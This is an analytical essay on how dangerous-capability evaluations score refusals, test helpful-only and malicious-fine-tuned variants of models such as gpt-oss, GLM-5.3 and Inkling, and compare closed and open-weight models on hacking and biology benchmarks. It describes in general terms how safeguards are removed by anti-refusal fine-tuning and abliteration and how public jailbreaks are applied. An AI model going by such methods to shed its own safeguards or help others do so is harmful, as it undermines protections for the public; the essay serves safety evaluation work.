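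When a model refuses some of the questions in a test, evaluators have to decide how to count them. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right. There are three common ways to score it:

- Counting refusals as wrong answers gives the raw score, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.
- Leaving refusals out gives the refusal-corrected score, 60%.
- Counting refusals as right answers gives an upper bound, 36% + 40% = 76%.

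Suppose the model refuses a share r of the questions and has accuracy a on the rest. If its accuracy on the refused questions would have been q, its score without refusals would be (1 − r)a + rq. Nobody observes q, so this score could be anywhere from 36% (if q is 0%) to 76% (if q is 100%). The refusal-corrected score assumes that q equals a, meaning that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. The score without refusals would be 48% if q were 30%, and 72% if q were 90%.

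SecureBio reports refusal-corrected VCT scores. OpenAI instead publishes the raw score and the upper bound, which it calls "refusal-adjusted". The two terms are easy to confuse. For GPT-6 Astra on the VCT, OpenAI reports a refusal-adjusted score of 63.1% and SecureBio reports a refusal-corrected score of 57.8%.

The table below shows GPT-6 Astra's results on the four tests OpenAI uses for its High threshold in biology, which concerns meaningful help to novices. The middle column is calculated from OpenAI's two figures, assuming that refused questions earned no credit in the raw score.

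| Test | Raw score | Refusals left out | Upper bound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On three of the tests, how refusals are counted doesn't change the outcome, because the raw score and the upper bound are on the same side of the threshold. The exception is the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 questions about things people usually learn only by doing the work or knowing others who have. GPT-6 Astra got 38 right and apparently refused 16. It would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach the threshold of 48, and probably would have got them, since it answered 86% of the other questions correctly.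 OpenAI counts the test as passed, which seems right for a test meant to catch dangerous ability.

The upper bound can mislead comparisons between successive models, because it rises when a model refuses more questions. If the model in the first example had refused only 10% of the questions, with the same 60% accuracy on the rest, its upper bound would have been 64% instead of 76%. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's reported scores to safety training that made the model refuse more.

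### When the correction fails

A model tends to refuse questions on the most dangerous topics rather than a random sample of questions. It may know less about these topics because the information is scarce or the developer filtered it out of the training data, in which case the refusal-corrected score would be too high. If the dangerous questions are easier than the others, the score will be too low.

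The problem grows with the refusal rate. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had higher refusal-corrected scores, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. If a model refuses 90% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right, its score without refusals could be anything from 7% to 97%. SecureBio rightly marks such results on its charts, fading the points for models that refuse more than 25% of the test and adding a warning sign above 90%.

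Even at a 35% refusal rate, the ranking is uncertain. Suppose GPT-5.4 got 66% right on the questions it answered. Without refusals, it could have scored anywhere from 43% to 78%, so it might be much worse or much better than GPT-5.5. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered would be fairer because it would remove the advantage of skipping hard questions, but it would still leave the refused topics untested.

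The correction also assumes that evaluators can tell a refusal from an answer, which was difficult with GPT-5.5. The model partly or completely refused 23% of the attempts at an earlier screening-evasion task but typically submitted a partially correct answer anyway. In one of the protein-design tasks, every run contained a refusal, yet the model still earned points because it suggested a safer alternative and then worked on it in a way that met many of the original criteria.

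SecureBio excluded every run with a refusal statement from its corrected scores for those tasks, even if the model then solved the problem. This rule is consistent but discards evidence of ability. Counting such runs as zero would be worse for a test of the product, since a user can still get most of a dangerous answer after the model apologizes. To measure safeguards, evaluators should grade what the model provided and record separately whether its response included a refusal statement.

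### Faults of special variants

Testing a version of the model without safeguards avoids most of this arithmetic, but that version is not quite the model the public gets. A developer can make one by keeping a copy from before refusal training or by removing the refusals later. An early copy may lack abilities that the released model gained from further training, and removing refusals may damage other abilities.

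OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra contain small differences in both directions.

| Proxy task | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only variant | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP2 protein function (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only variant was worse on the SHP2 task and better on the other two. These tasks are mostly harmless, so refusals probably explain little of the difference, and some of it may be chance. None of the scores came close to a threshold, so the choice of variant did not affect OpenAI's conclusion, but it could matter for a model near a threshold. An earlier OpenAI model, o1 from 2024, also scored higher on two tests with its mitigations than without them.

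It is sensible to test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did for SHP2. Taking the higher of two noisy scores biases the result slightly upwards, but that matters less than underestimating the model.

Evaluators can also check for damage by running every variant on a test that they all rarely refuse. On SecureBio's VCT chart, four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra all score between about 59% and 62%. The similar scores suggest that the changes in safeguards had little effect on the model's knowledge of virology. They are weaker evidence about long agentic tasks, where a small loss of reliability at each step can compound. If a variant is 99% as reliable as the original at each of 50 necessary steps, it will finish the task about 61% as often.

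The other common fault is that developers keep changing a model while outsiders test it. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on the one OpenAI described as representative of the launch candidate, along with a railfree version of the same checkpoint. Because both versions came from the same checkpoint, readers can attribute most of the difference between them to the safeguards. If the railfree model had come from an earlier checkpoint, a low score could have meant either that the final model was no more dangerous or that the model had become more capable since then.

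### How the large developers describe their variants

For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra with its refusal training and publishes both the raw score and the upper bound. For the Critical threshold, it also reports results from a helpful-only version, because it has trained its models to refuse many of the relevant tasks. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that protect the public product, so they measure only one layer of protection.

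SecureBio's outside assessment of GPT-6 Astra covered four configurations: an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only ("bio-railfree") checkpoint and two with safeguards. OpenAI specifies in its summary of the results that the VCT scores came from the ordinary checkpoint and the screening-evasion score from the helpful-only one. Identifying the checkpoint behind each score is good practice, because readers who assumed that all the scores came from the same model would misjudge it.

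Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during training. Some had been through broad safety training, some were helpful-only, and one was the final release candidate. Early tests give warning of a dangerous ability, but the final candidate still needs its own tests because a model can improve late in training.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared the safety tests of eight developers. It recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai ran their final rounds of biology and chemistry tests on the version of the model they released. It recorded no such statement for Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Only Anthropic's entry mentions helpful-only variants, though other developers may have used them without saying so. A helpful-only model differs from the released one, so the claim to have tested the released version presumably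 does not cover every result in Anthropic's report.

Google's entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the company's metrics and its human and model baselines for biology and chemistry, but no safeguard configuration. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to specify the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test.

Even a report that mentions safeguards can leave unclear which ones were off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both models succeeded. AISI ran the tests "with cyber safeguards disabled" and warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. But "cyber safeguards disabled" on its own could mean that only the classifiers were off or that the models also had no refusal training. SecureBio found with the early GPT-6.2 Astra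 variant that much can depend on refusal training.

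## Testing an open-weight model as others could modify it

People can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model without the developer's help, and the developer cannot recall the model after release. A test of the released version therefore covers only use of the unmodified model.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI asked it long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. It refused them all and scored about 0%. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above the human expert level of about 20%. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and criticise the practice, in recent open-weight releases, of estimating possible harm from how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts.

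Tests of resistance to jailbreaks have the same weakness. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreak prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but cautioned that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

Modification can also add abilities. In Z.ai's own tests, listed on its *GLM-5.3* page, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Both were built on the same base model, so all of the improvement came from later training. Z.ai had already published the weights of GLM-5.2, so an outsider could have attempted something similar. Few outsiders have Z.ai's data, staff and computers, but the example shows that further training can make a model much more dangerous than it was at release, even if evaluators tested it then with every refusal removed.

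### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. Evaluators train the model, as a bad actor might, to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, to see the worst case before anyone else can produce it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because the model was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

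OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the exercise: whether an adversary could bring the model up to OpenAI's High threshold in either field, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. The imagined adversary has technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

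OpenAI used two kinds of training. Anti-refusal training brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero and left general ability intact. OpenAI then tried to add skill through domain training. For biology, it trained the model on expert material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it used 264 hacking challenges in which the model has to break into a system or decode something to find a hidden string.

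The table compares the fully trained biology version with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 for the comparison.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | Worse | About the same as all three | Above 20% |
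| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 | Below their 80% consensus score |
| ProtocolQA | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Clearly better than all three | Below 36.4% |

SecureBio's four tests gave similar results. On average, the trained model scored about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so the trained model was probably below it too.

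The hacking results hardly changed. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and ended three points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. This is plausibly because, as Wallace and colleagues suggest, gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks and browsing helped in only about 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. They estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code offline, but not when trying to stay unnoticed on someone's network.

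Extra training can add more to hacking ability than Wallace and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their training data were limited, with no examples of undiscovered flaws in real software, and that their scaffold was simple. GLM-5.3's gains a year later came from training on a far larger and more varied set of tasks.

They also checked whether filtering had made gpt-oss weaker at biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before training it, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without such a cut. The filtering therefore seems to have achieved little. An adversary may also gain little by putting the material back, although OpenAI did not try this.

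OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in either field, even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the abilities of open-weight models in biology. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. The second finding depended partly on timing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests and closed most of the gap between gpt-oss-120b and other open-weight models.

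The comparison favoured gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools. If gpt-oss gained only a small lead with these advantages, its lead would probably have been even smaller on equal terms. That supports OpenAI's claim about added risk, but the comparison did not show how dangerous the other three models could become with the same fine-tuning and tools.

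### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of these 17 as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR considered five of the six highly urgent ones done and the sixth only partly addressed.

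Two of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test on errors in published protocols. It mattered more than the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time because o3 had already passed the expert score on those, so a model that also passed ProtocolQA might count as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested every model. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled the test, which matters because a model that has never practised a skill may perform worse than an attacker could make it perform.

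In response to three other recommendations, OpenAI stated its assumptions about the adversary, showed how performance changed with more attempts, and separated refusals from real failures. METR notes that OpenAI published the plots of repeated attempts for only one evaluation.

The review fell short on the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached the High threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could judge whether OpenAI had trained the model hard enough, but without this information it could not check whether the resulting scores belonged below the High threshold.

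The review was also narrow in scope. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask METR to assess the overall risk or whether to publish the weights. METR also did not consider actors with more resources than the adversary OpenAI imagined. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate reasons and then publishes the result for anyone to use. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and final papers.

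OpenAI also declined to measure how well an open-weight model could fill the gaps left by a closed model's refusals. It reasoned that closed models rarely refuse the harmless proxy tasks in these tests, so the result would be uninformative. This is fair for the proxy tasks, but a real attacker could ask a strong closed model for the innocent-looking parts of a project and use a modified open-weight model for the rest. Testing either model alone would not measure what an attacker could do with both.

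### Removing safeguards from models of different sizes

OpenAI studied one model, whereas Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from ten in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. Five were from Meta's Llama-3 family and five from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, with sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. For each model, they multiplied the share of dangerous requests it complied with by its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related subjects. The "safety gap" is how much this product rises when the safeguards are removed.

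Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the versions with safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' knowledge. Both before and after, accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. If a model's score is its compliance rate multiplied by its accuracy, raising compliance from 5% to 95% would raise the smallest model's score from about 3% to 52%, and the largest model's from about 4% to 81%.

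The gap therefore grows mainly because larger models contain more knowledge, not because their safeguards are easier to remove. Someone who tested only the released versions would see scores of 3% and 4% and could easily think the two models were equally safe.

These scores are rough. A model may answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones, and fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10–30 percentage points. Abliteration, which edits the model directly to remove refusals, reduced that accuracy little or not at all. The study gives stronger evidence that refusals hide a model's knowledge than that any of these models could help someone build a weapon.

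*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) covered more ways of tampering, applying nine kinds to 21 open-weight models. They ranged from harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident to deliberate attempts to remove them. For each combination of model and tampering method, it tried up to 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. All 21 models scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how compliant, specific and convincing a harmful answer is.

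Without the limit on lost ability, evaluators may mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. The worst-case version of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test when no limit was applied. A model like that complies with every request but is of little use to an attacker.

Five of the 21 models had extra training meant to make their safeguards harder to remove, and it mostly failed. One defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before anyone had tampered with it. In further experiments, some defences did better against a weakened attack, and one reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might stop careless or poorly equipped users, but none withstood the full-strength attacks.

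The University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, is somewhat misleading about which models the team tested. The largest of the 21 had about 8 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Smaller follow-up tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone probably offers no protection. But the study measured compliance, not dangerous ability, and did not test models that had never learned the hazardous material.

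### What other developers did before release

Three more recent cases show how differently developers handle the problem: Meta's Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters; Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab; and GLM-5.3.

| Model | Did the developer test modified versions? | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes, with refusals removed and with extra training in biology and hacking | Method, results, comparisons and its response to reviewers |
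| Code World Model | No | Detailed scores for the released version and three other open-weight models |
| Inkling | Yes, with refusals suppressed, plus a worst-case fine-tuning study | Its conclusion, with no scores for the modified versions in the model card |
| GLM-5.3 | The model page does not mention any | Capability scores, but no safety-evaluation results on the model page |

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed numerical results. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, Code World Model solved 10 at least once in ten attempts. The comparison models, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b, solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully took over any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that releasing Code World Model would add little risk.

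But Meta did no malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak, because using an "uncensored" copy of an open-weight model takes no such expertise, and Wallace and colleagues point out that such copies of many models are publicly available. Some responses in Meta's tests also looked like partial refusals. gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a strategy for a hacking challenge without carrying it out, which may help explain why it solved none of the hard challenges. The ranking might have been different if Meta had removed refusals from all four models. Meta acknowledges the value of fine-tuning and says it intends to try it in future evaluations.

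Thinking Machines Lab went further with Inkling, which it released in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports tests of refusal-suppressed variants in biology, chemistry, nuclear and radiological threats, and cybersecurity. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) adds that it ran a fine-tuning study to draw out worst-case abilities and gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which tested the model on weapons and hacking. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

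That is the right kind of test, but outsiders can't check its conclusion from the model card. The card's safety scores include a 78% refusal rate on adversarial requests in the FORTRESS benchmark, the best of the six open-weight models listed, but this is for Inkling before anyone modifies it. Thinking Machines Lab also sells a fine-tuning service, and at launch it was still studying how customers' fine-tuning affects safety. This is a significant gap because Inkling is promoted as a good base for customisation.

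Z.ai, by contrast, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights until August 28 because the model had become better at hacking than expected. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during that time. It planned to limit the model's usefulness for attacks while preserving its value for defence.

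Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities but, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, had not intended the large improvement in exploiting them. An unexpected gain like this is a good reason to delay release. Two weeks is enough time to remove refusals and repeat the main tests, though training the model further and testing the result would be rushed. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell how much of this Z.ai did or whether its changes to the model would survive fine-tuning. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after release. The head start for defenders may have been the more lasting benefit, if the partners used it to find and fix flaws.

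### How much effort is enough

Many people can cheaply remove a model's refusals, so every developer of a capable open-weight model should test a version without them. Training a model to gain new abilities costs far more, and it is less clear how much of this training an evaluator should have to do.

Evaluators can save effort by running the least demanding tests first. If the model crosses a capability threshold once its refusals are removed, they can skip the more demanding training. Otherwise, they need to train it further before they can claim that an adversary could not push it over the threshold.

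OpenAI assumed an adversary with a generous budget for the size of the model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, so a budget in the millions might have paid for the original run again. In OpenAI's scenario, the adversary mostly lacked the expertise to build such a model. The same money buys less additional training for a larger model, and a state could spend much more.

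The budget is also only part of the effort. OpenAI's cyber training added little skill despite the company's excellent infrastructure, perhaps because there were too few realistic tasks to train on. An adversary with better data might achieve more with less computing power. Evaluators should therefore report the kinds of data and tools they used as well as the budget.

They should also consider future adversaries. A closed model's developer can test again when a new training method appears and tighten the safeguards if necessary. For an open-weight model, the relevant adversary is the most capable one who will use the weights while they are still useful, perhaps with methods that did not exist at release. A margin below the threshold therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A model that stays just below a threshold after six weeks of training by its own developer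 is a poor candidate for release.

### The marginal-risk argument

Some open-weight releases add little danger because similar models are already available. Testing a new model after worst-case training can overstate the danger it adds if the older models it is compared with haven't had the same training. Suppose a new model scores 45 on a hacking test after malicious fine-tuning, and the best existing open-weight model scores 38 as released. The new model seems to add seven points, but if the same fine-tuning would raise the older model to 44, it adds only one.

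This is a good objection to an unequal comparison, and training both models would resolve it. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to train every model they compared. Training even one rival would help, preferably the strongest available model that an attacker could afford to run.

The argument is also persuasive when the new model is nearly a copy of an old one. Keeping the new model private would do little to stop an attacker and would deny the public its benefits. OpenAI gave added risk more weight for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases because few interventions are possible once a model's weights are public.

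As a general rule for releases, though, it can fail badly. Suppose the threshold for serious danger is 50 and the best open-weight model scores 40. If each new release scores three points higher than the last, the next four will score 43, 46, 49 and 52. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the fourth release crosses the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend considering absolute risk too.

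The baseline may also be unsafe already. Showing that a new model is no worse than those available is not very reassuring if nobody has measured how dangerous the available models are. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and Meta later compared Code World Model with gpt-oss, an Alibaba model and one of its own. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign in 2025 that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

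Benchmark scores can also miss some of the added risk. Thinking Machines Lab says that finding no advance in a model's dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing abilities easier to misuse. A model that is no more capable than its rivals but runs on much cheaper hardware could give many more people access to the same abilities.

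Z.ai could not use this argument for GLM-5.3's hacking ability. It reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3, an open-weight model with about the same general ability. When the jump is that large, a developer has to justify release on the basis of absolute risk or the benefit to defenders.

### How hosting changes the result

Two people testing the same open-weight model can get different scores because they run it differently. One common reason is compression, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so the model needs less memory. Inkling's full version needs at least 2 terabytes of GPU memory, while its compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. The smallest compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up about 217 gigabytes, or roughly 2.3 bits per parameter instead of 16.

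Heavy compression can make a model less capable, so to estimate the worst case, evaluators should test the full weights or a compressed version they have checked against the full weights. Testing a heavily compressed version is still useful because many more people can run it. However, OpenAI did the final training of gpt-oss with the weights already compressed to about four bits, so the compressed version of that model is the right one to test. Dombrowski and colleagues had to compress the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to fine-tune it on their hardware, which might have lowered its scores slightly.

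Settings also affect how well a model performs. gpt-oss works properly only with its own chat format, and in long conversations the host is supposed to delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. GLM-5.3 has three levels of reasoning effort and uses the highest unless the host chooses another. A provider that picked the lowest to save money would offer a weaker model under the same name. Meta found that Code World Model did better on written biology and chemistry questions without its usual system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Meta reports the best result from several prompts, which is the right choice for a test of ability.

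Even the speed of the host can affect a score. ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, gives a model a fixed amount of time. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit. In two hours, a model can write at most 828,000 tokens at 115 tokens per second, but only 288,000 at 40 per second. Z.ai adjusted the time limits using a standard speed for each of the three models it ran, so that a slow server would not lower any model's score. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by limiting tokens instead of time.

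Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company without downloading the weights. The company may add filters, hidden instructions or limits on the length of answers. For example, Thinking Machines Lab encourages businesses that build on Inkling to put a separate classifier around it. A test through such a service measures the host's safeguards as well as the model, and the result may change when the host updates its software. Other hosts may add no protection. The licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only from companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service.

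For a dangerous-capability test, evaluators should therefore run the weights themselves if they can. If they must use a provider, they should check a few of the developer's published scores first, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and record the provider, the date, the compression and the settings. They can test popular hosts separately to find out what protection ordinary users get.

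## Comparing closed and open-weight models on equal terms

Evaluators who compare a closed model with an open-weight one have to decide which safeguards to leave on, and their choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose a closed model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks with no safeguards, 45 with its refusal training in place, and 15 with classifiers on as well. An open-weight model that refuses nothing solves 40. The open-weight model is then 20 tasks behind if the closed model has no safeguards, five behind if it has only refusal training, and 25 ahead if it has both safeguards.

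### Three designs

| Design | Question it answers | Which model it flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Products as the public gets them | What will each model do for an ordinary user? | On ability, the one that refuses less, usually the open-weight model. On safety, the closed model, if testers give up after one refusal |
| System-level safeguards off, refusal training left in | How well does each model do on the tasks it accepts? | The one that refuses less, but by a smaller margin |
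| All safeguards removed | What could each model do with nothing in its way? | Neither on ability, if evaluators try equally hard with both. On risk, the open-weight model, because hardly anyone can get the closed one in this form |

When SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.7's refusals left the cyber benchmark unfinished, which shows why it is hard to compare models' abilities by testing them as products. The Next Web reports that SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking and biology, but an unfinished benchmark is weak support for the hacking estimate, at least for Opus 4.7. The refusals are better evidence of what users could get from each model, since someone who simply asked for help with these tasks would have got it from GLM-5.2 but mostly not from Opus 4.7.

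Closed products also differ greatly from one another. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A comparison that used only plain requests would miss these jailbreaks and make both models look safer than they are.

Removing every safeguard is the best way to compare ability, but evaluators can't do this with a closed model unless the developer gives them a helpful-only variant. OpenAI came close to such a comparison when it tested its modified gpt-oss against a helpful-only o3, although only gpt-oss got the extra training. Readers can also easily mistake the result for a measure of present danger. If a helpful-only closed model scores 60 and an open-weight model scores 40, the open-weight model may still be the greater risk, because anyone can download it.

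### CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models

For its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested capabilities with only the system-level safeguards turned off, and tested safeguards on the models in the form available to the public. These are some of the capability scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
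| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, captured 2.7 times as many ExploitBench markers as GLM-5.2, but the two are within two points of each other on the science questions. All four models score near the top of that test, so it barely distinguishes them. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software benchmark, whose answers the models had not seen in training.

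### Whether the design was fair

GLM-5.2 probably lost little on ExploitBench to refusals, but the closed models may have lost more. CAISI does not report how often refusal training interfered with their performance in the capability tests. If Opus 4.8 refused a fifth of the tasks, scored zero on them and would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest, its score without refusals would rise from 38.1% to about 48% (38.1 / 0.8). Correcting for such refusals would widen GLM-5.2's deficit, so the finding that it trailed the closed models is fairly safe.

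The opposite bias arises because people can modify downloaded weights. CAISI did not abliterate or fine-tune GLM-5.2. Abliteration would have raised the score little on tasks the model already accepted, but further training might have raised it a lot, as GLM-5.3's later score of 54.4% suggests. The 21.4% score reasonably measures GLM-5.2 as released but is a poor estimate of what a skilled group could achieve by modifying it.

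Each model had the same budget, but evaluators can define an equal budget in several ways. On ExploitBench, CAISI allowed 300 messages per task, which favours a model that does more work in each message. On CTF-Archive and PortBench, it allowed one million weighted tokens. Tokens the model writes count in full, while the text it reads adds 23% of the unique tokens plus 2% of all tokens read, including repeats. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 unique ones, but rereads its growing record until it has read 20 million in total, uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens. This weighting is sensible because rereading costs much less than writing.

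An attacker, however, has a budget in dollars rather than tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' list prices. One Opus run therefore costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs. The extra runs don't help against a network that locks the intruder out after the first attempt. But for work that an attacker can repeat without being detected, such as searching downloaded code for flaws, a comparison at equal token budgets favors the more expensive model.

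For the safeguard tests, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model, which is fairer than using the same prompt on all of them. GLM-5.2 ran without added protections. CAISI did not include Mythos Preview in these tests, which makes sense because the public could not use it.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Counting compliance alone can therefore mislead, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then provide very little. CAISI did not grade the biology answers for accuracy, so detailed answers counted the same whether they were right or wrong.

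### Kimi K3, and two scores for GLM-5.2

Two weeks after that report, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which evaluates a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes again switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best closed models.

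The percentage understates how far Kimi K3 was behind the most capable closed models. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 earned all of its credit that way. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The number of tasks on which a model achieves arbitrary code execution is a better measure of whether it can finish an attack than its overall score.

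The institutes also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

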